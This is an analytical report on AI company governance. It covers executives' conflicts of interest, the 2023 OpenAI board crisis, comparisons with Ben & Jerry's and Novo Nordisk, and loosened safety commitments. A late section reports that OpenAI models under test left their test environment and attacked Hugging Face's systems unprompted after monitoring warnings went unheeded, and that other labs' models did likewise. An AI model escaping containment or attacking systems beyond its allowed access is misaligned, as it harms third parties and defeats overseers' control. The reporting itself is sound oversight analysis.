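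By contrast, some directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 felt they knew too little about his startups to tell how he might benefit from OpenAI's deals. Their account and Taylor's could both be true, since Taylor joined after the dismissal. The new board set up an audit committee to review conflicts and adopted a stricter policy, but it has not published the details, so outsiders can't check whether the policy would have caught the earlier problems.

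### What the rules require and what they miss

If an AI company is thinking of buying power from an energy company that its chief executive owns a third of, the executive should first tell the board about the stake and anything else that might affect the decision. A company listed on an American stock exchange must also disclose publicly any deal above $120,000 in which a director or senior executive has a material interest. An investment of less than 10% in the other business doesn't normally count as material. Although Altman's stake in Helion is far above 10%, his stake in Cerebras is far below it, so OpenAI might not have to report the $10 billion Cerebras deal because of his stake even once it is listed. OpenAI isn't listed now, its filing with the SEC is confidential, and Altman has ruled out a listing in 2026.

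Disclosure lets other people decide how much weight to give the executive's advice. It does not by itself change the decision, and it works badly for a person who has invested in hundreds of companies, because any of them might later become a supplier.

After disclosing a stake, an executive normally steps back from the decision, which lawyers call recusal, but how far they step back varies a good deal. Altman said that his recusal over Helion covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". He had already asked the board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion, and had vouched for it as a good deal. In 2024 he took part in negotiating a $200 million data deal with Reddit, in which he also held a large stake. He testified that the board had asked him to because he knew the background best, that other people were in the room, and that the board would approve the final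 terms. He called this "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal". The arrangement may have been sensible, but Altman was still helping to set the price of a deal with a company in which he held a stake.

Recusal can't stop employees from knowing what their boss owns. Some OpenAI staff found the proposal to invest in Helion unnerving and stayed out of the online channel set up to discuss it because they feared their words would end up in court. Recusal also doesn't cover general strategy. Altman said that "a huge percentage" of his time goes into securing energy and computing power, and until March he did this while chairing an energy company. A decision to build many more data centres would make every future source of electricity more valuable, and no chief executive of an AI company could recuse themselves from that decision.

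Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, generally protects a conflicted deal from legal challenge if directors with no stake in it know the important facts and approve it in good faith. Approval by shareholders with no stake, or proof that the deal was fair to the company, can also protect it. OpenAI's refusal to invest in Helion is the best evidence that people at the company can turn down something Altman wants. But directors usually have to rely on management for information, and those who work well with a chief executive may not want to refuse often.

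US tax law also bars a charity's earnings from going to its insiders and lets the charity benefit private interests only incidentally. Suppose a charity pays $120 million for electricity worth $100 million to a company that one of its directors owns outright. The director has to repay the extra $20 million with interest and pay a tax of $5 million, plus another $40 million if they don't repay in time. The rule automatically treats a business as an insider only when insiders control more than 35% of its votes, so a holding of about a third, like Altman's in Helion, might fall just short. The rule also applies most clearly to OpenAI's nonprofit, but the for-profit company signs most of the deals.

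The tax rule has a larger gap, because it covers only unfair prices. Helion could sell electricity to OpenAI at the market rate, and the contract could still persuade investors that the technology works and add billions to Helion's value. The question for the mission would be whether OpenAI would have chosen Helion if OpenAI's chief executive had owned none of it.

None of these steps applies to leaders' largest holdings, which are shares in their own companies. The law doesn't normally treat these shares as a conflict, because executives gain or lose alongside every other shareholder. Delaware's statute on public benefit corporations goes further and provides that owning the company's stock does not, on its own, give a director a conflict when balancing profit against the public benefit. So Brockman, with $30 billion at stake, and Amodei, with $20 billion, need not step aside from a decision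 about when to release a model. The practical case for this is that otherwise hardly anyone who built such a company could help run it. Anthropic's response is to have trustees choose most of its directors, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes those trustees as "financially disinterested".

Conflict-of-interest rules don't cover ambitions for control or standing. An executive with such an ambition has nothing to disclose, and recusal wouldn't work because the ambition affects nearly everything the executive does.

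### Whether a leader without shares is free of conflict

The table shows how much each leader would lose if a delayed release cut their own company's value by 4%, the figure used in the earlier example of three invented leaders.

| Leader | Stake in own company | Direct loss from a 4% fall |
|---|---|---|
| Brockman | About $30 billion | $1.2 billion |
| An Anthropic founder | $19.9 billion at the offer price | $800 million, of which $160 million comes from the part they would keep |
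| Altman | None held directly | Almost nothing |

Altman's choice not to take stock did remove one conflict. When OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back Astra, he had far less money directly at stake than Brockman did. In October 2026, Dina (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*, reported an interview in which Altman told Vanity Fair that the mission would come first once OpenAI was public. If the company missed its profit targets and the shares dropped, he said, "Then it falls." That is easier to say for someone who owns only what he called a "tiny, tiny sliver" of the company, through an old investment by Y Combinator, and the promise has not yet been tested.

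A leader without equity can still have a conflict of interest. Altman's outside investments gave him a large personal interest in which energy company OpenAI dealt with. Money may not be his main motive, though. He told Vanity Fair that he used to be very motivated by it but no longer wants more "stuff". Asked whether he does the job for power, he said that this "would be closer to true", then described wanting the most interesting and impactful job in the world and the chance to leave a mark. A person can want those things and serve the mission well, but holding no shares doesn't weaken those ambitions.

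### Whether shares would align a leader with the company

The attorneys general argued that because Altman has no equity, his interests have "only limited alignment with OpenAI's financial performance", and they worried about the losses that state pension funds could suffer after an IPO. Listed companies commonly pay executives in stock to align their interests with the company's performance. Altman now regrets not taking shares, because he thinks people distrust a leader whose motives they can't understand.

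Suppose OpenAI gave Altman 2% of the company, worth $17 billion at the April valuation. If it then invested $500 million in Helion and lost all of it, his share of the loss would be $10 million, far less than the $9 billion that the proposed investment would have added to his Helion stake. The grant would therefore hardly change his reasons for wanting the deal. But it would give him a new reason to dislike caution, because a delay that cut OpenAI's value by 4% would cost him $680 million.

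The attorneys general were writing on behalf of future shareholders, but humanity might be better off with a chief executive who doesn't mind if the share price falls. Protection from deals like the one proposed with Helion comes from another common practice that Jin and Clark mention, barring senior executives from holding large stakes in outside businesses. OpenAI's board could require Altman to sell his stakes in its suppliers without giving him any stock in return. The board would then be relying on him to mean what he says about not wanting more money, and a successor might not feel the same way.

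## What decides the outcome when a board confronts a chief executive

A board that can order its chief executive to sell an investment can usually dismiss the chief executive too, but either decision works only if other people go along with it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". For example, shareholders have formal authority over a board, but the board may follow its top executives, who often approve whatever their divisions propose.

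Aghion and Tirole explain the gap mainly by who knows what. In their model, a principal and an agent, such as a board and a chief executive, have several possible projects. Some are very bad, and neither side knows at first which ones. A board that investigates successfully picks the project it likes best. A board that learns nothing would be choosing blind, so it approves the chief executive's proposal as long as the two don't want wildly different things. The chief executive then has real authority without formal authority. Before subtracting the cost of investigating, the board can expect to gain

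*E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B*

Here E is the chance that the board learns what the projects are worth, and e is the chance that the chief executive does. B is the value to the board of its favourite project, and α is the fraction of B that the board gets, on average, from the chief executive's favourite.

Suppose the board has a 20% chance of being informed, the chief executive has a 90% chance, and α is 0.6. In practice, the board then decides 20% of the time and the chief executive 72%, and in the remaining 8% neither knows enough to act. The board gets 63% of what it would get with full knowledge. If it works harder and raises its chance of being informed to 50%, while the chief executive's stays at 90%, it gets 77%. But a chief executive who expects the board to overrule him has less reason to investigate. If his chance falls to 60%, the board gets only 68%.

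The subordinate also gains real authority when the superior is overloaded, when a decision is urgent, and when several superiors must agree before intervening. Aghion and Tirole add that a subordinate may tell a superior less if the superior has the final say and the two have very different aims. A part-time board overseeing a fast-growing AI company is exposed to most of these problems.

The basic model leaves out the possibility that the subordinate will quit, because Aghion and Tirole assumed that the superior's choice never leaves the subordinate worse off than doing nothing. They note that quitting becomes important if the choice can impose a large loss. A person or group's outside option is what it can do if it walks away. An engineer with an equally good job offer risks little by threatening to resign. The board then has to consider its own outside option, which is to run the company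 without that engineer, or without all its engineers.

### OpenAI, November 2023

OpenAI's board had almost complete formal power. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) describe the arrangement and reconstruct the crisis from press reports. The nonprofit's directors chose their own successors and controlled the for-profit company. Microsoft held 49% of that company and had committed up to $13 billion, but investors couldn't remove the directors. A notice advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

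Around noon on Friday, November 17, four of the six directors told Altman on a video call that they were removing him as chief executive and as a director. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive; Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a management scientist at the RAND Corporation. Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, wasn't on the call and resigned the same day. The board named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. Microsoft learned of Altman's removal a few minutes before the public did.

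In its announcement, the board said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job. It gave no other reason for removing him, and no examples.

Over the weekend, Microsoft publicly supported OpenAI's new leadership but privately pressed for Altman's return. Thrive Capital and other investors also campaigned for him, and OpenAI's senior managers negotiated with the board on his behalf. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One director replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission.

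On Sunday, November 19, the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. It told staff in a memo that dismissing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission". Microsoft responded by announcing that Altman, Brockman and colleagues would join it to lead a new AI research team.

Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff weakened the board in a way that investors' complaints could not. Directors who believed that OpenAI had become dangerous might have accepted its collapse. But if the staff moved to Microsoft, they would keep building the same technology at a company where the nonprofit had no say. By holding out, the board would then have lost its company without slowing the work very much.

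By Monday, about 700 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever both signed it, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. On Wednesday, November 22, the board gave in and Altman became chief executive again, though he didn't get his board seat back until March 2024. D'Angelo was the only director to stay, and two new directors joined him. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

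The staff stood to lose money as well as their chief executive. When the board acted, a sale of employee shares was pending, and by February 2024 it let them sell at nearly triple the previous year's valuation. If the company had collapsed, their shares would probably have been worth very little. A mass departure would have ruined the sale, so the employees who had signed the threat to leave did best if the board gave way and nobody had to go. That makes it hard to know how many would have left. The threat was still believable because Microsoft had the money and a strong reason to hire them.

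*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* attributes Altman's return to the combined power of Microsoft and a workforce that OpenAI couldn't replace. The order of events supports this, since investors' pressure alone didn't move the board over the weekend, and the board gave way two days after the staff letter.

### Why the board dismissed Altman

Press accounts at the time described a fight over safety. According to the reports Fried and Reiter collected, some directors worried that Altman was turning research into products too quickly and without telling them enough. The board learned of ChatGPT's release only after it had happened. Altman had also clashed with Toner over a research paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's.

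Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that a later independent review instead attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, and that people still dispute exactly what happened. The finding fits the board's original statement, which was about candour and didn't mention safety. But the two explanations are harder to separate than the review's wording suggests, because a board that depends on its chief executive for information can't judge whether a product is safe if it doesn't trust what he says. The directors could have lost confidence in Altman and acted because they could no longer oversee safety, even if they didn't object to any particular model.

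Aghion and Tirole's work suggests that poor communication can also result from the conflict. If a chief executive thinks the board might stop a launch, he has a reason to tell it less. The theory can't show that Altman did this, and he described himself in court as honest and trustworthy.

*Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that former directors criticized Altman's honesty and integrity when they testified in the 2026 trial over Musk's lawsuit, and notes that such criticisms weren't new. Sworn testimony deserves more weight than an anonymous quotation because a witness can be cross-examined and punished for lying. But this testimony came from people on one side of the dispute, and the jury decided the case on timing without ruling on who had been honest in 2023.

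No public evidence shows that Altman put personal ambition above the mission, or that the directors dismissed him for a bad reason. They may have been right to doubt his candour and still been unprepared for what followed. They had told Microsoft almost nothing in advance, and the first successor they chose joined the campaign to bring Altman back.

### Ben & Jerry's, 2021 to 2025

The ice cream company Ben & Jerry's had a board with much narrower powers. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to a board of 11, with two seats for its own appointees. The other nine directors chose their own successors, and only they could remove one another. According to Fried and Reiter, the agreement gave the independent directors primary responsibility for the company's social mission and for protecting the brand, and let them block uses of the trademark that they reasonably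 judged to damage it. Unilever controlled money and operations and appointed the chief executive, who directed the staff.

The arrangement lasted for two decades without an open break. The directors say they even stopped Unilever from closing a Vermont factory in 2008. In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract after 2022. It said that selling in the West Bank and other territory that Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders was inconsistent with its values.

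The announcement showed how little the directors controlled. The chief executive, a Unilever appointee, added a promise that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The directors hadn't agreed to this and had to contact NBC News to say so. It was also difficult for the company to keep that promise while ending sales in the territories, because Israeli law forbids companies from refusing customers based on where they live.

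At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's shares or bonds under laws against boycotting Israel. New York's fund held $111 million of its stock. The licensee, Avi Zinger, sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him permanent rights to make and sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. Zinger no longer needed the company's consent each time his licence came up for renewal, so the directors who had tried to end his sales had no way to stop them.

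The board later sued Unilever and won some concessions. In a December 2022 settlement, Unilever promised to buy almonds from a Palestinian cooperative and to give $5 million to human rights groups. Unilever then rejected the groups that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, had picked for the first half of the money, and an arbitrator found its refusal reasonable. A second lawsuit followed in 2024.

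Unilever's final response was to separate its ice cream business as The Magnum Ice Cream Company, which it completed in December 2025. The new owner imposed a nine-year limit on directors' terms, which removed Mittal and two others, and required the rest to sign its code of conduct. They resigned rather than sign, leaving only the owner's two appointees. The former directors went back to court in early 2026 to challenge the new rules.

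Each side accused the other of breaking the 2000 agreement. Unilever's lawyers described Mittal as "recklessly" focused on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, while the directors said they were fulfilling their responsibility for the mission. Fried and Reiter side with Unilever on this point, arguing that the historical mission was about matters such as sustainability and philanthropy. But the company's articles also commit it to eliminating injustice in "local, national and international communities", which gives the directors a better case than Fried and Reiter acknowledge. The articles also call the mission "nonpartisan", which supports Unilever's position. Fried has disclosed that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes he and Reiter discuss.

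### Whether mission bodies do too much

Fried and Reiter argue that a mission body can do too much as well as too little. The usual criticism is that it will do too little, because investors, founders and staff with shares will gradually weaken it. The opposite risk arises because investors can replace ordinary directors and tie their pay to the share price, but a self-appointed mission body answers to nobody, and a goal such as benefiting humanity is too open-ended for anyone to reward its members for achieving it. The members may therefore harm both investors and the mission. Fried and Reiter call this combination "double trouble", and the chance of it "Ben & Jerry's risk".

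One analysis counts only three companies with both a body that can override investors and a mission that clashes sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. It treats Anthropic as a partial exception because a large enough majority of its shareholders can end its trust. The other two have full protection from investors, and both had a public breakdown. Fortune (2026) presented this record as a warning just as Anthropic filed to go public.

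Two cases can show that something is possible but provide very little evidence of how often it happens. If 22% of such arrangements failed, two out of two would still fail about 5% of the time, so by the usual statistical standard the record is compatible with any failure rate from about 22% to 100%. The two arrangements also lasted for very different periods before breaking down, about 21 years at Ben & Jerry's and four at OpenAI. Fried and Reiter acknowledge the small number of cases and don't claim that every such board will fail. They say ordinary directors would probably have avoided both crises, but they don't compare these boards with ordinary ones that dismissed a popular chief executive or quarrelled with an owner.

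The evidence of harm to investors is also mixed. Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value around the time of the announcement, but it had just published disappointing results, and one report that Fried and Reiter cite links the fall to rising commodity prices. They also mention that Unilever's chief executive resigned, but the news story they cite links his exit to a failed attempt to buy part of the drug company GSK and the arrival of an activist investor. OpenAI's investors came close to disaster in 2023 but were much richer three months later.

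It is harder to say whether the OpenAI board damaged its own mission. Press reports described Sutskever and Murati as among the more safety-minded leaders, and both eventually left and founded competing companies. Toner and McCauley wrote in 2024 that other senior safety staff had also left. Some of these people might have left anyway, and nobody knows how OpenAI would have behaved if the board had never acted.

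Fried and Reiter's strongest evidence is that both boards ended up with the opposite of what they wanted. But this may have happened because the boards had too little real authority for what they attempted. If OpenAI's staff had accepted Altman's removal, he would have stayed out. Unilever couldn't have given away part of the Ben & Jerry's trademark if the Ben & Jerry's directors had controlled it in practice. Fried and Reiter mention in a footnote that these directors may have misjudged the limits of their power.

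The two explanations call for different remedies. If mission bodies tend to be reckless, investors need a way to dismiss them, as they have at Anthropic. If mission bodies tend to overestimate their strength, they need better information, their own money and staff support before they act. Both could be true of the same board, and the two cases aren't enough to tell the explanations apart.

### Novo Nordisk, 2025

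The Novo Nordisk Foundation forced a change at Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of Ozempic and Wegovy. In November 2024 the foundation's holding company had 28.05% of the capital but 77.28% of the votes, according to Novo Nordisk, because it holds shares with extra votes, as Zuckerberg does at Meta.

By October 2025 Novo Nordisk's share price had fallen 56% in a year as the American company Eli Lilly overtook it in weight-loss drugs. The company had already changed its chief executive, and the new one, Mike Doustdar, planned to cut 11% of the workforce. The board wanted to add a few directors with new skills and keep most of the others, but the foundation wanted a much larger change, and quickly. Hipwell and Parker (2025) reported in *Novo chairman to step down in board rift over pace of change* that the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, called the disagreement "a matter of speed and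 scope". He thought the board had been too slow to see how the American market was changing.

On October 21 the board's chair, Helge Lund, announced a special shareholders' meeting and explained that the board had considered the foundation's "control of the majority of votes" (Novo Nordisk, 2025). Instead of fighting the foundation, Lund, his deputy and five independent directors said they would leave. On November 14 shareholders elected Sørensen as chair, along with three other new directors. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the third-largest shareholder, had said it would abstain (The Financial Express, *Norway's sovereign wealth fund to abstain from Novo Nordisk board vote*, 2025). The fund held 1.79% of the shares, too few to stop the foundation, though abstaining could embarrass it.

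The directors gave up because the foundation had the votes. OpenAI's board also had the votes, but it lacked several of the foundation's other advantages. Sørensen had run Novo Nordisk from 2000 to 2016 and had joined its board as an observer some months before the dispute, so he didn't depend on the directors to tell him what was happening. The foundation had candidates ready to replace them. It also supported the new chief executive, so managers had no reason to organise against it. The directors who left were the ones it wanted to replace, and the four elected by employees stayed.

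The foundation's aims also suited investors better than OpenAI's did. It exists to give its companies a stable base and to fund scientific, humanitarian and social work, and that work depends on Novo Nordisk's profits. Fried and Reiter leave the company out of their count for this reason. The case therefore shows that a controlling foundation can win a fight over how to restore profits, but not that it could win a fight to give them up.

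Winning also left Sørensen in an awkward position, since he now chairs both the company and the foundation that is supposed to oversee it. The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) said he would stay for two or three years to support the new management and find a successor. He promised to look after all shareholders' interests. In an interview with Kongskov (2026), *Carlsberg-ejers forperson om Rebiens træk*, Majken Schultz, who chairs the foundation that controls the brewer Carlsberg, said she would never do what he had done.

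### The three cases compared

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Ben & Jerry's, 2021–2025 | Novo Nordisk, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who challenged whom | The nonprofit's board challenged the chief executive | The independent directors challenged Unilever | The foundation challenged the company's board |
| Votes | The board had full control | The directors controlled mission and brand, and Unilever the rest | The foundation had over 70% |
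| Money | Microsoft and other investors | Unilever | The company paid its own way |
| Staff loyalty | Overwhelmingly with Altman | Unclear, but staff answered to Unilever's appointee | Unclear, but the foundation backed the new chief executive |
| Information | Mostly with Altman and his managers | Mostly with Unilever, which ran operations | The foundation's chair knew the company well and attended board meetings |
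| Who could leave | Nearly all the staff, for Microsoft | Unilever, by giving up the Israeli business and later the whole company | The directors, whom the foundation wanted to replace |
| Who won | Altman | Unilever and then Magnum, with a lawsuit pending in early 2026 | The foundation |

At OpenAI, the side with the majority of board votes lost. In all three cases, the side that won could manage without the other. Altman and the staff could go to Microsoft, Unilever could dispose of the business, and the foundation could elect new directors. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, as are Fried and Reiter's two, and no chief executive resisted in the Novo Nordisk dispute. But the pattern fits the theory and leads to some definite predictions about AI companies.

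### What to expect at an AI company

A body charged with protecting a developer's mission will probably lose if it tries to dismiss a popular chief executive and the staff can leave together for a company with enough money and computers to employ them. Leading AI developers are unusually vulnerable to this because much of their value lies in what a fairly small number of researchers know, and several rivals would be glad to hire those researchers. OpenAI's board, for example, couldn't have replaced the roughly 700 employees who threatened to leave in 2023.

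The size of the staff's financial stake could help or hurt the board. Employees waiting to sell shares will resist anything that threatens the sale. Once they have sold, they have less reason to defend the share price, but they can also afford to resign over a decision they dislike. Their beliefs about the mission should then matter more. A board would be in a much stronger position if most researchers shared its worries and would refuse to follow the chief executive elsewhere.

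Smaller interventions should succeed more often than dismissals. A three-month delay does most employees little harm, and hardly anyone would move to a competitor because of it. OpenAI's safety committee twice asked for a delay and met no pushback, which fits this, though the harm from those delays is unknown.

A board that intends to remove a chief executive has a better chance of succeeding if it prepares. It needs a successor who will stay on its side, evidence it can show staff immediately, and some assurance that the main supplier of computing power won't hire everyone who leaves. OpenAI's directors had none of these. The need for secrecy makes this difficult, since a chief executive who hears of the plan can start organising first. Schultz's approach at Carlsberg avoids part of the problem. She wants the company to know in advance if the foundation has any "red lines", and wants advisers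 ready in case of a crisis. An AI company's board could likewise tell staff and investors beforehand what conduct would lead it to dismiss a chief executive, so that a dismissal wouldn't shock them.

Open confrontations will probably be rare, because directors who expect to lose have little reason to start one. Fried and Reiter doubt that OpenAI's current directors will hold back its technology in the near future. They point out that the company presumably chose these directors to behave differently from the old board, that engineers could take a cancelled project elsewhere, and that competitors are close enough to make it less useful for OpenAI to hold back alone. A board that doesn't challenge its chief executive may therefore agree with them, or it may have concluded that it would lose.

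Boards can also become more assertive over time. The first independent directors at Ben & Jerry's had served quietly before the sale, and nobody in 2000 expected their successors to fight Unilever over Israel. A future AI board might be bolder, and its staff might have fewer other places to work. If such a board removed a popular chief executive and most of the researchers stayed, that would be good evidence that the outcome at OpenAI in 2023 depended on Microsoft's offer and a badly prepared dismissal, and that boards charged with protecting a mission are not bound to lose.

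## Safety commitments under commercial and political pressure

Conflicts between mission and ambition often arise when a company could lose a launch date, a contract or its place among the leading developers by keeping a safety commitment, meaning a published promise to test, restrict, delay or halt a model under stated conditions. Outsiders learn most about the company's priorities from what it does in that situation. Few of these conflicts end in a fight over who runs the company.

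Suppose an observer thinks a company's leaders are equally likely to put the mission first or their own gains first. If safer products also sell better, both kinds of leader will make them safer, and the observer learns nothing about motives from seeing them do it. Now suppose that delaying a model is expensive, and that mission-first leaders would delay it 80% of the time and self-interested leaders 20%. Seeing a delay should raise the observer's confidence that the mission comes first from 50% to 80%. But if the delay also wins praise from customers and regulators, self-interested leaders might choose it 60% of the time, and the observer's confidence should rise only to 57%.

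A broken promise counts against leaders in the same way, but only to the extent that leaders who put the mission first would have kept it. They might have broken it too if it turned out to be a bad promise. A leader may also lose very little from a cost to the company, as with Altman, who has almost no OpenAI stock.

### Promises that OpenAI and Anthropic loosened

| Commitment | What the company first promised | What replaced it |
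|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computing power for superalignment | July 2023: "20% of the compute we've secured to date", over four years | May 2024: OpenAI disbanded the team and spread its work across other groups |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | December 2023: release only models whose risk is "medium" or lower after safeguards | April 2025: release more capable models with sufficient safeguards, which OpenAI "may adjust" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
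| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023: pause training of more powerful models if safety procedures fall behind | February 2026: publish safety goals and regular risk reports, and delay development if Anthropic leads the field and considers the risk of catastrophe significant |

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which researched how to control AI much more intelligent than people. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to the 20% of computing power OpenAI had promised, and that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Leike resigned that month and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

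The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not 20% of what it would have later. If OpenAI had 100 units then and ten times as much four years later, the team was due 20 units in total, or 2% of the later stock. OpenAI disbanded the team after only ten months, and it could have planned to provide most of the computing power near the end of the four years. That makes it hard to prove that OpenAI broke the promise as written, though a team that can't get chips in its first year has good reason to doubt that it will get them later.

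Competition is the simplest explanation, because the same chips could train and run products that customers were paying for. OpenAI's leaders may also have believed that safety research would do better inside other teams, which was the company's stated reason for the change. The team had also lost influence because Sutskever had helped to dismiss Altman six months earlier. No public evidence shows that anyone refused the team chips for personal gain or out of resentment.

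The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for testing models for severe dangers and deciding what safeguards they need. Before using the 2025 clause about rivals, OpenAI says it would confirm that the risk in the world had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic's policy already contained a similar provision.

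The argument for the clause is sensible. If anyone can already download a model that helps attackers, withholding a similar one protects nobody and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. But if several companies use such a clause, they could loosen their safeguards one after another. If one company's safeguards rate 2 out of 10, a more careful company can drop from 8 to 3 and still be more protective, and a third can then point to two competitors with weak safeguards. Each step might add too little risk to seem meaningful.

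The clause also gives discretion to someone with an interest in using it. According to Stokel-Walker, an internal group at OpenAI assesses risks and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether to release a model. The nonprofit's safety committee can overrule that decision and halt a release. The clause therefore shows that OpenAI wanted room to respond to competitors, but it doesn't show how its leaders would use that room.

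Anthropic's change was larger, because its original policy came close to a promise to stop. The company gave several reasons when it published the new version on February 24, 2026. Its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Some of the protections it had planned for future models, such as security against the most capable governments, might be impossible for one company to achieve. The US government had shown little interest in regulation that would hold rivals to the same standard. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development.

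These reasons are consistent with putting the mission first, and the new policy added, among other things, risk reports every three to six months. But the old rule mattered most in the situation Anthropic described, where capabilities had outpaced the company's ability to show that they were safe. Anthropic also had far more to lose by stopping in 2026 than when it wrote the rule, since investors had valued it at $380 billion earlier that month. Leaders could have made the same change to protect the mission, the company's position or their own shares. Anthropic's rules required the board to consult the trustees, who have no financial stake, and a published account of their advice would help show which of these motives explains the change.

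### The warnings before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without being told to. Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had emailed senior executives to say that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during testing, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives answered that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The two employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

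OpenAI's own investigation found other missed chances. In late May, its staff saw models leaving their test environment and let the evaluation continue (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). Later evidence also suggests that the two employees had asked for the right thing. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when OpenAI ran its new monitoring system on a replay of the incident, the system raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the breach. That is a long warning, even for a system designed with the advantage of hindsight.

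The New York Times described the emails as part of a wider pattern of giving security a low priority. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times report, cites Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the security company Abundant Security, who thought OpenAI looked like a laboratory that had grown very fast and cared more about beating competitors than strengthening its own infrastructure. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns, and acts on flaws that outside researchers report. He also acknowledged that its safety work needed to improve faster.

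The executives' answer is unusually direct evidence of a trade-off, because they gave the release date as their reason. It doesn't show why the date mattered so much to them. A company may hurry to keep customers, to stay ahead of a rival it considers less careful, or to raise the value of its shares. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, blames a "greedy company" and calls for new management, but the emails don't establish greed as the motive, though it is possible.

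Staff told The New York Times that Greg Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made most day-to-day security decisions and that Altman wasn't closely involved. Brockman's stake of close to $30 billion gave him a strong financial interest in a timely release. But it also gave him an interest in avoiding a scandal, and a manager with no shares can be impatient about a deadline too.

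Commercial pressure may not be the whole explanation either. According to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), some employees were already raising security concerns before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. The company had much less revenue to protect then, and it may have kept poor habits from its years as a small research laboratory. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models got out of test environments and attacked other systems, so the problem isn't limited to one company's leaders. It would help to know how many warnings OpenAI's executives received in those months and how many they acted on, since ignoring nearly all of them would suggest a policy rather than a mistake.

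### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic faced a deadline from the US Defense Department in the same week that it revised its scaling policy. The company and the department had signed a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement.

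The department said it had no plans for either use, but that suppliers shouldn't dictate how the military used their tools. It threatened to cancel the contract and to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to agree. Amodei replied that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

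On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Anthropic sued in two courts. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that officials had probably violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them. On April 8 a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law while it considered Anthropic's challenge. It thought the military's freedom to choose its technology in wartime outweighed the financial harm to one company.

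Losing the contract was a small sacrifice. Even if Anthropic had earned all $200 million in a single year, that would have been about 1.4% of its annualized revenue, which was $14 billion in February. The designation was a much bigger risk, because it could make military contractors and other cautious customers drop Claude. Anthropic's finance chief told the court that the government's actions could cost the company billions of dollars in 2026. The Pentagon had threatened the designation before Amodei refused, so he knew he was risking far more than the contract.

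The refusal also brought rewards. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that weekend. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's deadline and said it contained similar limits. After strong criticism, OpenAI amended the agreement to protect more explicitly against domestic surveillance, and Altman admitted that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Anthropic may have expected some public sympathy, and if it had agreed, it would have had trouble keeping researchers who objected to such uses. But it could hardly have relied on app downloads to make up for losing government contractors.

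Money is therefore a poor explanation for what Anthropic did, at least in the short run. A desire for status is harder to rule out, since the dispute made Amodei known around the world for defending a principle. A desire for control would also have been a reason to refuse, because accepting the department's terms meant letting someone else decide what Claude could do. The commitment was also narrow. Anthropic supported most military uses, and it objected to autonomous weapons partly because current models weren't reliable enough.

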